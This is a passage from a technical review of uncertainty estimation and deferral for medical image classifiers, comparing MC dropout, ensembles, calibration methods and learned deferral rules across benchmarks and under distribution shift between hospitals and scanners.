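- the Laplace approximation and SWAG, which both build a distribution of plausible weights around a trained network
- an ensemble of three separately trained networks
- TrustScore, which compares an image's distance to the nearest training image in the predicted class with its distance to the nearest one in any other class
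- ConfidNet, a second network that estimates the probability the first one gave to the true class
- DUQ, which measures the distance to the centre of each class

For MC dropout, they tested the predicted class's probability in the average output and the entropy of that output, but not the variance. Running more than 10 passes brought no notable improvement. That finding applies to the average, which stabilizes after far fewer passes than the variance does.

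The datasets differed widely in difficulty. The table gives accuracy for the first four and disease AUC for the two with two classes:

| Images | Classes | One pass | Average of 10 dropout passes | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT slices | 11 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.921 |
| Colon tissue | 9 | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.853 |
| Kidney cells | 8 | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.682 |
| Breast ultrasound | 3 | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.742 |
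| Chest X-rays | 2 | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.877 |
| Retinal photographs | 2 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.918 |

Averaging dropout passes hardly changed the quality of the predictions, so comparing it with the baseline tests almost only how well the uncertainty scores rank those predictions. The ensembles classified better on every dataset.

None of the methods consistently beat the baseline at detecting errors, not even the ensembles, which made better predictions. Bernhardt and colleagues found the same with two other network designs, although they left SWAG, ConfidNet and DUQ out of those tests because of the computation they required. TrustScore did well on some datasets but significantly worse than the baseline on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's internal features separated the classes less clearly.

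Misclassification AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, well above chance but far from perfect. Bernhardt and colleagues also found that, on most datasets, the scores still missed a very high share of errors when set to flag 20% of correct predictions. By a rough calculation, a score with an AUROC of 0.75 would still miss about 45% of errors at that setting, assuming the scores of correct and wrong predictions follow normal distributions with the same spread.

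The benchmark's breast ultrasound test set has only about 156 images, with around 40 errors. Its colon tissue images for training and testing came from different clinical centres, so that test did not purely measure performance on familiar images.

### Why the benchmark left entropy out of two-class tasks

For chest X-rays and retinal photographs, Bernhardt and colleagues set the threshold for calling an image diseased to give 20% false positives on validation images, rather than using 0.5. Entropy is still highest at a predicted probability of 0.5, so they left it out of the comparison on these images.

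With a decision threshold of 0.3, a classifier calls an image diseased whether its probability of disease is 0.35 or 0.5. If the probabilities are right, that call is wrong 65% of the time at 0.35 and 50% of the time at 0.5. Entropy would defer the 0.5 image first, even though its call is less likely to be wrong. The probability of the predicted class would correctly defer the 0.35 image first. This matches the rule that Franc and colleagues proved for a fixed classifier, which is to rank by the chance that its actual prediction is wrong.

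With two classes, the usual identity between the scores therefore holds only if the classifier predicts the more probable class. Many screening programmes set a lower threshold to avoid missing disease. They should use the probability of the class they report, which is not the maximum class probability when they report the less probable class.

### Reconciling the early studies with the benchmark

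The retinal task in the 2022 benchmark is the one Filos and colleagues used, with the same images divided into the same two classes. Since both studies took the plain and dropout scores from the same networks, the disagreement needs another explanation.

One possible explanation is that the networks differed. Filos and colleagues' networks had a disease AUC of 0.82, against 0.90 for Bernhardt and colleagues' ResNet-50, and their plain output ranked errors unusually badly. Assuming normal distributions as before, a misclassification AUROC of 0.75 would put about 80% of the errors in the least certain half of the images. Filos and colleagues' plain output put 56% there. The comparison is loose because the thresholds differed, but averaging had more room to improve on their networks' plain output. The higher dropout rate may also have made the average differ more from a single pass.

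The later benchmark is better evidence on whether averaging helps, because it covers more kinds of image and stronger networks. It has no results on variance, for which the direct evidence comes from two other studies. Leibig and colleagues found that the standard deviation and the entropy of the average performed about equally well. In Tan and colleagues' retinal study, the average was more efficient than the variance for finding missed disease. Neither study gives a clinic a reason to prefer dropout variance to the average of the same passes.

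### What changes the order in newer studies

Several studies from 2026 use only maximum class probability to decide which predictions to defer. They compare networks and training methods, so they show how much the quality of that score can vary.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, published in August, trained networks on two collections of ultrasound images with ten classes each. They used ten random starts for every design. One comparison kept the architecture the same and changed only the training loss, from ordinary cross-entropy (log loss) to evidential deep learning. The evidential method treats the outputs as amounts of evidence for each class and includes a penalty that pulls the evidence towards zero. Macro-F1 averages a measure of precision and recall over the classes:

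| Collection and training loss | Macro-F1 | AURC | ECE, unscaled | ECE, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,403 images, cross-entropy | 0.783 | 0.051 | 0.078 | 0.031 |
| 4,403 images, evidential | 0.778 | 0.088 | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| 16,520 images, cross-entropy | 0.923 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 16,520 images, evidential | 0.927 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.013 |

The two losses gave similar macro-F1, so most of the difference in AURC probably comes from how they rank the cases. On the smaller collection, choosing by calibration error before temperature scaling would have favoured the evidential network, whose AURC was 73% higher. Scaling reversed the calibration ranking.

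Song and colleagues planned to measure AURC before and after temperature scaling, but they report only the unscaled values in their main results. With ten classes, scaling could have changed the ranking of predictions by confidence and narrowed or widened the gap. The evidential penalty may worsen this ranking much as label smoothing does, since both discourage confident outputs, but the audit did not test this.

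Sulman, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *CalibCause*, published in October, graded retinopathy from 0 to 4 and deferred the 20% of 10,263 test images with the lowest temperature-scaled top probability. They trained large "teacher" networks and then smaller "students" to imitate them. Some of the teachers used human ratings of image quality and others did without. The share of errors deferred is a calculation from the published accuracies:

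| Network | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, 80% kept | Share of errors deferred | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, no quality ratings | 0.865 | 0.923 | 54% | 0.055 | 0.033 |
| Student, quality ratings | 0.851 | 0.916 | 55% | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Teacher, no quality ratings | 0.849 | 0.883 | 38% | 0.149 | 0.025 |

The student in the second row and the teacher in the third have almost the same overall accuracy. After deferral the student is ahead by 3.3 points, nearly all from better ordering, possibly because a student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each image, which contains information about which images are difficult. Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount and adds no such information.

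Which network is best calibrated depends on the calibration method. The students have the lowest ECE after temperature scaling, but this teacher does after vector scaling. The training loss gave extra weight to rare grades. This probably shifted the class probabilities in a way that the constants in vector scaling could correct but a single temperature could not. Sulman and colleagues did not report deferral after vector scaling, so it is unknown whether the same constants would have improved the teacher's deferral order. They trained each of these networks only once and reported accuracy after deferral but not kappa, which could have moved in the opposite direction.

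### When a lower AURC only means higher accuracy

AURC can differ between networks that order their errors equally well. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, trained nine networks on 4,049 images of cervical cells in five classes. The last column below is an approximate calculation from their averages, with 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one:

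| Network | Accuracy | AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny | 0.982 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.968 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.913 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| EfficientFormerV2-S0 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.56 |

EfficientNet-B0 orders its errors about as well as Swin-Tiny, but it makes more of them, so its AURC is five times as high and nearly matches that of EfficientFormerV2-S0. EfficientFormerV2-S0 orders its errors poorly, since it is as accurate as ResNet-50 but has more than three times the AURC. When the nine networks are compared on calibration error in each one's worst-calibrated class, EfficientFormerV2-S0 has the lowest, but that would have been a poor reason to choose it for deferral.

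*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (September 2026) classifies 917 images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal. Averaging Swin-Tiny with a second network, TinyViT-5M, cut the mean AURC over five test folds from 0.0045 to 0.0022, while errors fell only from 31 to 25. Normalised AURC also fell, from roughly 0.12 to 0.07, so the gain came mainly from better ordering of the predictions rather than from higher accuracy.

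However, the pair was less well calibrated than Swin-Tiny, with an ECE of 0.034 against 0.025, and it missed 14 abnormal cells compared with 10 for Swin-Tiny. AURC gives missed abnormalities and false alarms equal weight, so a screening programme that is more concerned about missed abnormalities might still prefer Swin-Tiny alone.

### Reused calibration images and too few errors

Of the two cervical studies, only the one with 917 images used a good calibration method. The researchers set aside 15% of each fold's training images, fitted the temperature on those and measured everything on separate test images.

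Albzour and Lam trained every network three times on each of five fixed folds of the 4,049 images. To calibrate each of the 15 results, they fitted the temperature on the test predictions from the other 14, two of which covered the same images. They then kept either the scaled or unscaled probabilities, whichever had the lower ECE on the test fold. This can only make the reported ECE look better, and they describe their calibration figures as exploratory. AURC was probably less affected, because they did not choose the temperature to improve the ranking of predictions.

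Related images can also appear in both the training and test sets. Some cells in the larger cervical study came from the same original photograph, and the study did not keep them in the same fold. Song and colleagues had no patient identifiers, so they could not rule out that one patient's scans appeared in both sets. Such overlap tends to make accuracy look better than it would be on new patients, but its effect on how errors rank by uncertainty is harder to predict.

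A small number of errors limits comparisons between scores more seriously. In the study of 917 images, Swin-Tiny made no errors among its 18% most certain predictions, while the pair made none among its 73% most certain, but each figure depends on the position of a single misclassified image. Swin-Tiny's first error was at about the 169th place in the combined list, and that one error accounts for about a quarter of the combined AURC.

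In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, Albzour and Lam (2026) used a sound calibration method on 962 images of cervical samples in four classes. Temperature scaling cut Swin-Tiny's ECE from 0.073 to 0.004, but Swin-Tiny made only three errors. If one of those errors ranked in the middle by confidence instead of last, misclassification AUROC would fall by about 0.17, which is more than most of the differences between scores that researchers try to measure.

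## Images from new hospitals, scanners and populations

A clinic may use a classifier on images from a scanner or patient population that was not in the training data. If an image from a new scanner shows a disease the classifier was trained to recognize, the correct label is still one of its classes, so the prediction may be correct.

An image may also show a disease or a severity that was absent from the training data. The prediction can then be right only if one of the classifier's classes covers the new case. A network trained on retinopathy grades 0 to 2 cannot assign grade 4, but one that chooses between "refer" and "do not refer" can still refer a patient with grade 4.

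Some images are outside the classifier's task, such as a breast scan sent to a classifier for neck arteries. Every prediction on such an image is wrong, so the clinic should withhold it regardless of the classifier's confidence score.

### Strange images and wrong predictions

Researchers call identifying unfamiliar images out-of-distribution detection. They often measure how well a method does this by the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. This measure is called novelty AUROC here to distinguish it from misclassification AUROC.

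Detecting unfamiliar images and detecting errors can be completely different tasks. Suppose a clinic has 50 scans from its old scanner and 50 from a new one, and the classifier gets five wrong in each group. A score that is high for every new scan and low for every old one has a novelty AUROC of 1. Yet deferring the 50 new scans removes five of the ten errors, the same as deferring 50 scans at random would on average. The two tasks are much more closely aligned when the unfamiliar images belong to none of the classifier's classes, because every prediction on those images is an error.

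### Retinal photographs from another country

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, extended the benchmark by Filos and colleagues. They trained networks to detect moderate retinopathy or worse on 35,126 EyePACS photographs, mostly from the United States, and tested them on 42,670 more EyePACS photographs and 2,929 photographs from India. The Indian photographs came from different equipment and were noisier.

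Their dropout score was the entropy of the average output over five passes. With two classes, this ranks the images in the same order as the maximum class probability of that average. They did not test dropout variance. They trained and tuned the plain and dropout networks separately, so differences between the two do not come from the score alone. The table gives percent accuracy on the kept images, averaged over six random starts. The variational network learns an uncertainty for each weight.

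| Network | EyePACS, none deferred | EyePACS, 50% deferred | EyePACS, 70% deferred | India, none deferred | India, 50% deferred | India, 70% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88.6 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| Dropout | 90.9 | 97.4 | 98.1 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Ensemble of three plain networks | 90.3 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| Variational | 85.7 | 94.5 | 95.9 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |

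Accuracy without deferral fell by only a few points in India, but the uncertainty scores became much worse at ranking errors above correct predictions. These averages imply that deferring half of the EyePACS images removed about 82% of the plain network's errors and 86% of the dropout network's. In India, it removed about 55% for both, barely more than the 50% expected from random deferral. Raising the share deferred from 50% to 70% barely improved the dropout network's accuracy and made the plain network and the ensemble less accurate.

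The variational network was the least accurate of the four on EyePACS but the most accurate in India after 70% deferral, which a clinic could not have predicted from the EyePACS results.

Deferral looks even worse when measured by disease AUC. With 70% of the images from India deferred, AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.554 for the plain network and from 0.940 to 0.653 for the dropout network. Band and colleagues conclude that most methods did no better than random referral. However, disease AUC can fall even when deferral removes errors, so the accuracy figures are a better guide here, and they show a small benefit with 50% deferred. In Jaskari and colleagues' test, deferral by entropy also raised weighted kappa on images from India.

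Before deferral, every network in the table had a higher disease AUC in India than on EyePACS. A hospital that checked only AUC would have concluded that the classifier worked well on the new images and missed the failure of its uncertainty score.

Tuning on a small labelled sample from the new source can help. In a second experiment, Band and colleagues still trained the networks only on EyePACS images, but they chose training settings, such as the learning rate and dropout rate, by accuracy under deferral on a mixture of EyePACS images and a separate set of 733 images from India. The networks' accuracy on images from India improved, and it rose more steeply as they deferred the first half of the images.

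### More severe disease than in training

Band and colleagues also trained networks on grades 0 to 2 only and tested them on 3,524 photographs of grades 3 and 4. All these eyes need referral, so accuracy is the share of severe cases the network detects. The last column gives novelty AUROC, with entropy as the score. The radial ensemble combines three variational networks that sample their weights in a different way.

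| Network | Accuracy, none deferred | Accuracy, 50% deferred | Accuracy, 70% deferred | Novelty AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.4 | 93.2 | 98.6 | 0.440 |
| Dropout | 86.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 0.349 |
| Ensemble of three plain networks | 74.5 | 89.8 | 97.0 | 0.568 |
| Radial ensemble | 54.4 | 58.0 | 60.6 | 0.797 |

Of the twelve methods in the benchmark, the radial ensemble was best at flagging the severe images as unfamiliar, and dropout was worst. But dropout was far better at detecting the disease and at deferring the cases it missed. A novelty AUROC below 0.5 means the network tended to be less uncertain about severe cases than about familiar images. That is reasonable if the signs of moderate disease are more obvious in severe cases, because "refer" is then a correct answer that the network can give with confidence.

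This test contains no healthy eyes, so it favours any network that labels images as diseased too readily. But the dropout network was also the most accurate of these four on familiar images, at 90.5%, so a bias towards "disease" is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Many sources of failure

Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores on six image collections, testing familiar images, artificially corrupted ones, new subtypes and sites, and classes absent from training. No method from the literature beat maximum class probability across this range. Maximum class probability, whether taken from one pass or from the average of 50 dropout passes, was best or close to best on all of these except new classes.

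Only one of the six collections is medical. Camelyon-17 contains images of tissue, in which a classifier looks for tumours, and one of its test sets comes from a hospital absent from training. The table shows results for a ResNet-50, averaged over ten training runs because they varied so much:

| Score | AURC, familiar | AURC, new hospital | Misclassification AUROC, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
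| Maximum class probability, one pass | 0.0101 | 0.143 | 0.712 |
| Entropy, one pass | 0.0101 | 0.143 | 0.712 |
| Maximum class probability, dropout average | 0.0069 | 0.151 | 0.700 |
| Entropy, dropout average | 0.0069 | 0.151 | 0.700 |
| Average entropy of the single dropout passes | 0.0069 | 0.151 | 0.700 |
| Mutual information of the dropout passes | 0.0074 | 0.164 | 0.668 |

Maximum class probability and entropy tie because there are only two classes. Averaging dropout passes improved AURC on familiar images, partly by raising accuracy from 94.0% to 95.2%, but the advantage disappeared at the new hospital. Mutual information, which measures only disagreement between passes, did worst there. It is the closest score in the table to dropout variance, which Jaeger and colleagues did not test.

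The plain network's accuracy was only 73.9% at the new hospital, which alone would raise AURC. But normalised AURC also rose, from roughly 0.14 to 0.47, so the network had also become worse at identifying its errors.

Dropout did much worse with a vision transformer. Its AURC at the new hospital was 0.304, compared with 0.063 for maximum class probability from a plain network. Accuracy was 60.5% with dropout and 83.4% without. The plain transformer was trained without dropout and at a different learning rate, so the difference in AURC reflects two different networks and is little evidence about the scores themselves.

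Jaeger and colleagues did not find that mutual information does best on new classes, although the theory that disagreement signals missing knowledge predicts it would. On wildlife photographs that included animals absent from training, mutual information had an AURC of 0.218, worse than the 0.175 for the average entropy within passes, which ignores disagreement.

One score designed to detect unusual images measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. With the transformer, this distance worked better than maximum class probability when a house-number classifier was given digits it had never learned (AURC 0.124 against 0.147), but worse on images from the new hospital in Camelyon-17 (0.095 against 0.063). Distance may still be useful in combination with maximum class probability, as in Shin and Kim's test.

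### Medical studies from 2025

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, separated novelty from error. Their main classifier decides whether a fetal ultrasound image shows the abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. They trained three other kinds of network on the same images to predict the scanner model, the image type or the mother's body-mass group. They combined each of the four kinds with eight uncertainty methods, including plain entropy, temperature scaling and the entropy of dropout predictions, and trained each combination from five random starts, for a total of 160 networks.

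All the main classifiers lost accuracy on images from a second site, and lost more on images from African clinics with less advanced scanners. For almost every uncertainty method, the networks trained to recognise scanners were the best at detecting these images as unfamiliar, which makes sense because they had learned to pick up texture and noise. But an image from a poor scanner can still show a brain clearly. When Wong and colleagues used the same uncertainty scores to decide which of the main classifier's predictions to withhold, scores from networks trained on the anatomical task generally gave higher accuracy at a given coverage.

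Wong and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a score by how well it detects novel images if the aim is to notice that a hospital's images have changed and the network may need retraining. If the aim is to refer doubtful cases to a doctor, they recommend directly testing how well the score selects predictions to withhold.

A benchmark from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin points the same way. Baur, Samek and Ma (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, tested 13 methods on X-rays labelled for 14 findings. They created unfamiliar images by adding noise, blur and masks:

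| Task | Measure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Detect corrupted images | Novelty AUROC | 0.55–0.99 |
| Detect wrong predictions | Misclassification AUROC | mostly 0.70–0.75 |
| Withhold uncertain predictions | Area under the accuracy-coverage curve | mostly 0.82–0.84 |

The choice of method mattered a lot for detecting corrupted images and much less for the other two tasks. SWAG was among the best methods at detecting corrupted images with a ResNet, but clearly worse than most at detecting errors.

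For each method, Baur and colleagues report the best of three scores: the entropy of the average output, the average entropy of the individual passes and the mutual information. Choosing the best score after seeing the results inflates the performance of methods that offer all three. The study also compared the last two scores directly on corrupted images. Mutual information was better for ensembles and a few other methods, but not for dropout with either network design. The Berlin benchmark did not include images from another hospital, so it shows how the tasks differ but does not measure how well deferral works at a new hospital.

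The carotid study has all three situations in one experiment. Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues, in *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*, a 2025 conference paper, used ultrasound images of neck arteries to separate patients at high and low risk of cardiovascular events. They compared dropout, with 110 passes, to the entropy of an ensemble of three networks. The test sets were familiar images, 87 images from a hospital in Athens and 780 breast scans:

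| Task | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Detect errors, familiar images | 0.593 | 0.751 |
| Detect errors, new hospital | 0.547 | 0.445 |
| Distinguish new hospital from familiar | 0.793 | 0.787 |
| Distinguish breast scans from familiar | 0.959 | 0.764 |

All figures are AUROCs. The dropout score flagged almost every breast scan as unfamiliar but was only slightly better than chance at detecting the dropout model's own errors. With 87 images from the new hospital, neither error-detection result there is clearly different from chance (0.5). The dropout and ensemble methods also used different network designs, and the paper gives a formula for the ensemble's entropy but none for the dropout score. The paper is therefore weak evidence about which method to choose, but it illustrates well that a method can be good at detecting unfamiliar images and poor at detecting errors.

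### Does a correction fitted elsewhere still help?

With two classes and one forward pass, temperature doesn't affect how scans rank by confidence, so a temperature fitted at the old hospital cannot harm the ranking at the new one. The probabilities may still be wrong. For example, the earlier classifier, whose logits always differ by 4, was right on 90% of held-out scans, so the correct temperature was about 1.8. If it is right on only 75% of scans at a new hospital, with the same logits, the correct temperature is 4/ln 3, or about 3.6. The old temperature would still give a confidence of 0.90, which is 15 percentage points too high.

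The tissue images show a gap of similar size. Jaeger and colleagues used Platt scaling to turn entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1. The expected calibration error (ECE) of this confidence was 0.01 on familiar images and 0.15 at the new hospital. The ECE of maximum class probability, which they left unscaled, rose from 0.01 to 0.14. For both scores, good calibration on familiar images therefore did little to ensure good calibration at the new hospital. In Band and colleagues' test, the dropout network's ECE rose from 0.03 on EyePACS to 0.09 in India.

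Adding a separate constant to each class's logit is riskier for deferral because it can change the order in which scans are deferred, even with two classes. In the carotid study, 27% of the original images were high-risk, compared with 77% at the Athens hospital. If only the class shares had changed, the logit difference for "high risk" would need to rise by about 2.2. A scan's high-risk probability would then move from 0.30 to 0.80, which could change its predicted class and its place in the deferral order.

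The label also changed meaning. High risk meant a cardiovascular event at the start or within three years in the original data, but symptoms or an artery narrowed by more than 70% in Athens. Correcting for prevalence alone cannot fix this difference. A hospital needs some labelled cases of its own to find out whether old constants still help. With three or more classes, it also needs them to check whether a temperature chosen to improve the order of predictions still does so.

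### A fixed threshold on a moving scale

Even when the order survives, the number of deferred scans may not. Suppose a clinic with a two-class classifier defers every scan with a maximum class probability below 0.80. On ten typical scans from its old scanner, the gaps between the two logits are

0.5, 1.0, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 2.8, 3.2, 3.6, 4.0 and 5.0

The clinic then buys a scanner with lower contrast, which halves every gap. Another clinic buys one with sharper edges, which doubles every gap. These are the confidences for the six least certain scans:

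| Scanner | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Scan 4 | Scan 5 | Scan 6 | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 2 of 10 |
| New, gaps halved | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 5 of 10 |
| New, gaps doubled | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 of 10 |

Scan 6 stays just above the threshold in the second row, at 0.802. The scans are in the same order in every row, but the specialist's workload more than doubles in one clinic and halves in the other. Halving the gaps has the same effect as a temperature of 2, so the order could also change with more classes or with dropout variance.

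A clinic can restore the deferral rate without labels by collecting scores from a batch of new scans and moving the threshold so that a fifth of the scores fall below it. If specialists have time for exactly two scans in ten, the clinic can instead send them the least certain fifth of each batch.

Using both scanners at once is harder. If the clinic pools the ten old scans with the ten whose gaps were halved and defers the four least certain, three of the four come from the new scanner, even if the classifier is equally accurate on both. The scores rank scans correctly within each scanner but not across the two. Separate thresholds would correct the share of scans deferred from each scanner, and separate temperatures could put the two sets of scores on one scale.

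Deferring the same share of images in a new population does not keep the error rate the same. When Band and colleagues deferred exactly half of the images in each dataset with the dropout network, it was wrong on 2.6% of the kept EyePACS images and 11.9% of the kept Indian ones. The novelty AUROC for India was 0.376 for both the plain and the dropout network, so both tended to be less uncertain on the Indian images, although they made more errors there. A fixed threshold set on EyePACS would therefore probably have deferred too few Indian images, and the error rate on the kept ones could have been even higher.

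Thresholds with a statistical guarantee can also fail on images from a new source. Jaeger and colleagues tested a method that picks the threshold with the highest coverage while keeping the error rate below 15% with a chosen probability. On CIFAR-100, the guarantee held for familiar images but began to fail as they corrupted the images more heavily. The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. Rabanser and Papernot treat such changes in source as a separate cause of poor deferral, and suggest adapting the network to the new source or giving more weight to training examples that resemble it.

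### Uncertainty scores or a learned deferral rule

Instead of setting a threshold on an uncertainty score, researchers can train a rule that decides which cases to defer to a specialist. Some rules also learn from the specialist's past answers, so they could defer a scan that the specialist is likely to read better than the classifier and keep a blurred one that the specialist would also misread. An uncertainty score alone cannot make this distinction. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compare the two approaches for medical images in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*

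Learned rules may have particular trouble at a new hospital. They have learned which images the classifier and the specialist got wrong at the old hospital, and the new hospital has different images and different specialists. Uncertainty scores do not depend on the specialist, so the change of specialists does not affect them, but they come from a trained network, so the change in images can still affect them.

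The tissue benchmark provides some evidence about learned scores, although none of these scores models a specialist. Deep Gamblers trains a network to produce an abstention score along with its predictions, while ConfidNet uses a second network to produce its score.

| Score | AURC, familiar | AURC, new hospital | Misclassification AUROC, familiar | Misclassification AUROC, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
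| Maximum class probability | 0.0101 | 0.143 | 0.892 | 0.712 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.0041 | 0.218 | 0.926 | 0.656 |
| ConfidNet | 0.0050 | 0.132 | 0.956 | 0.736 |

Deep Gamblers had the lowest AURC of all the ResNet-50 methods on familiar tissue images. At the new hospital, however, its AURC was much higher than that of maximum class probability, as it made more errors and its confidence scores separated them less well from correct predictions. ConfidNet remained slightly better than maximum class probability there. But on wildlife photographs its AURC was about twice that of maximum class probability, even on familiar images, so its good results on tissue images are not enough to make it a safe default.
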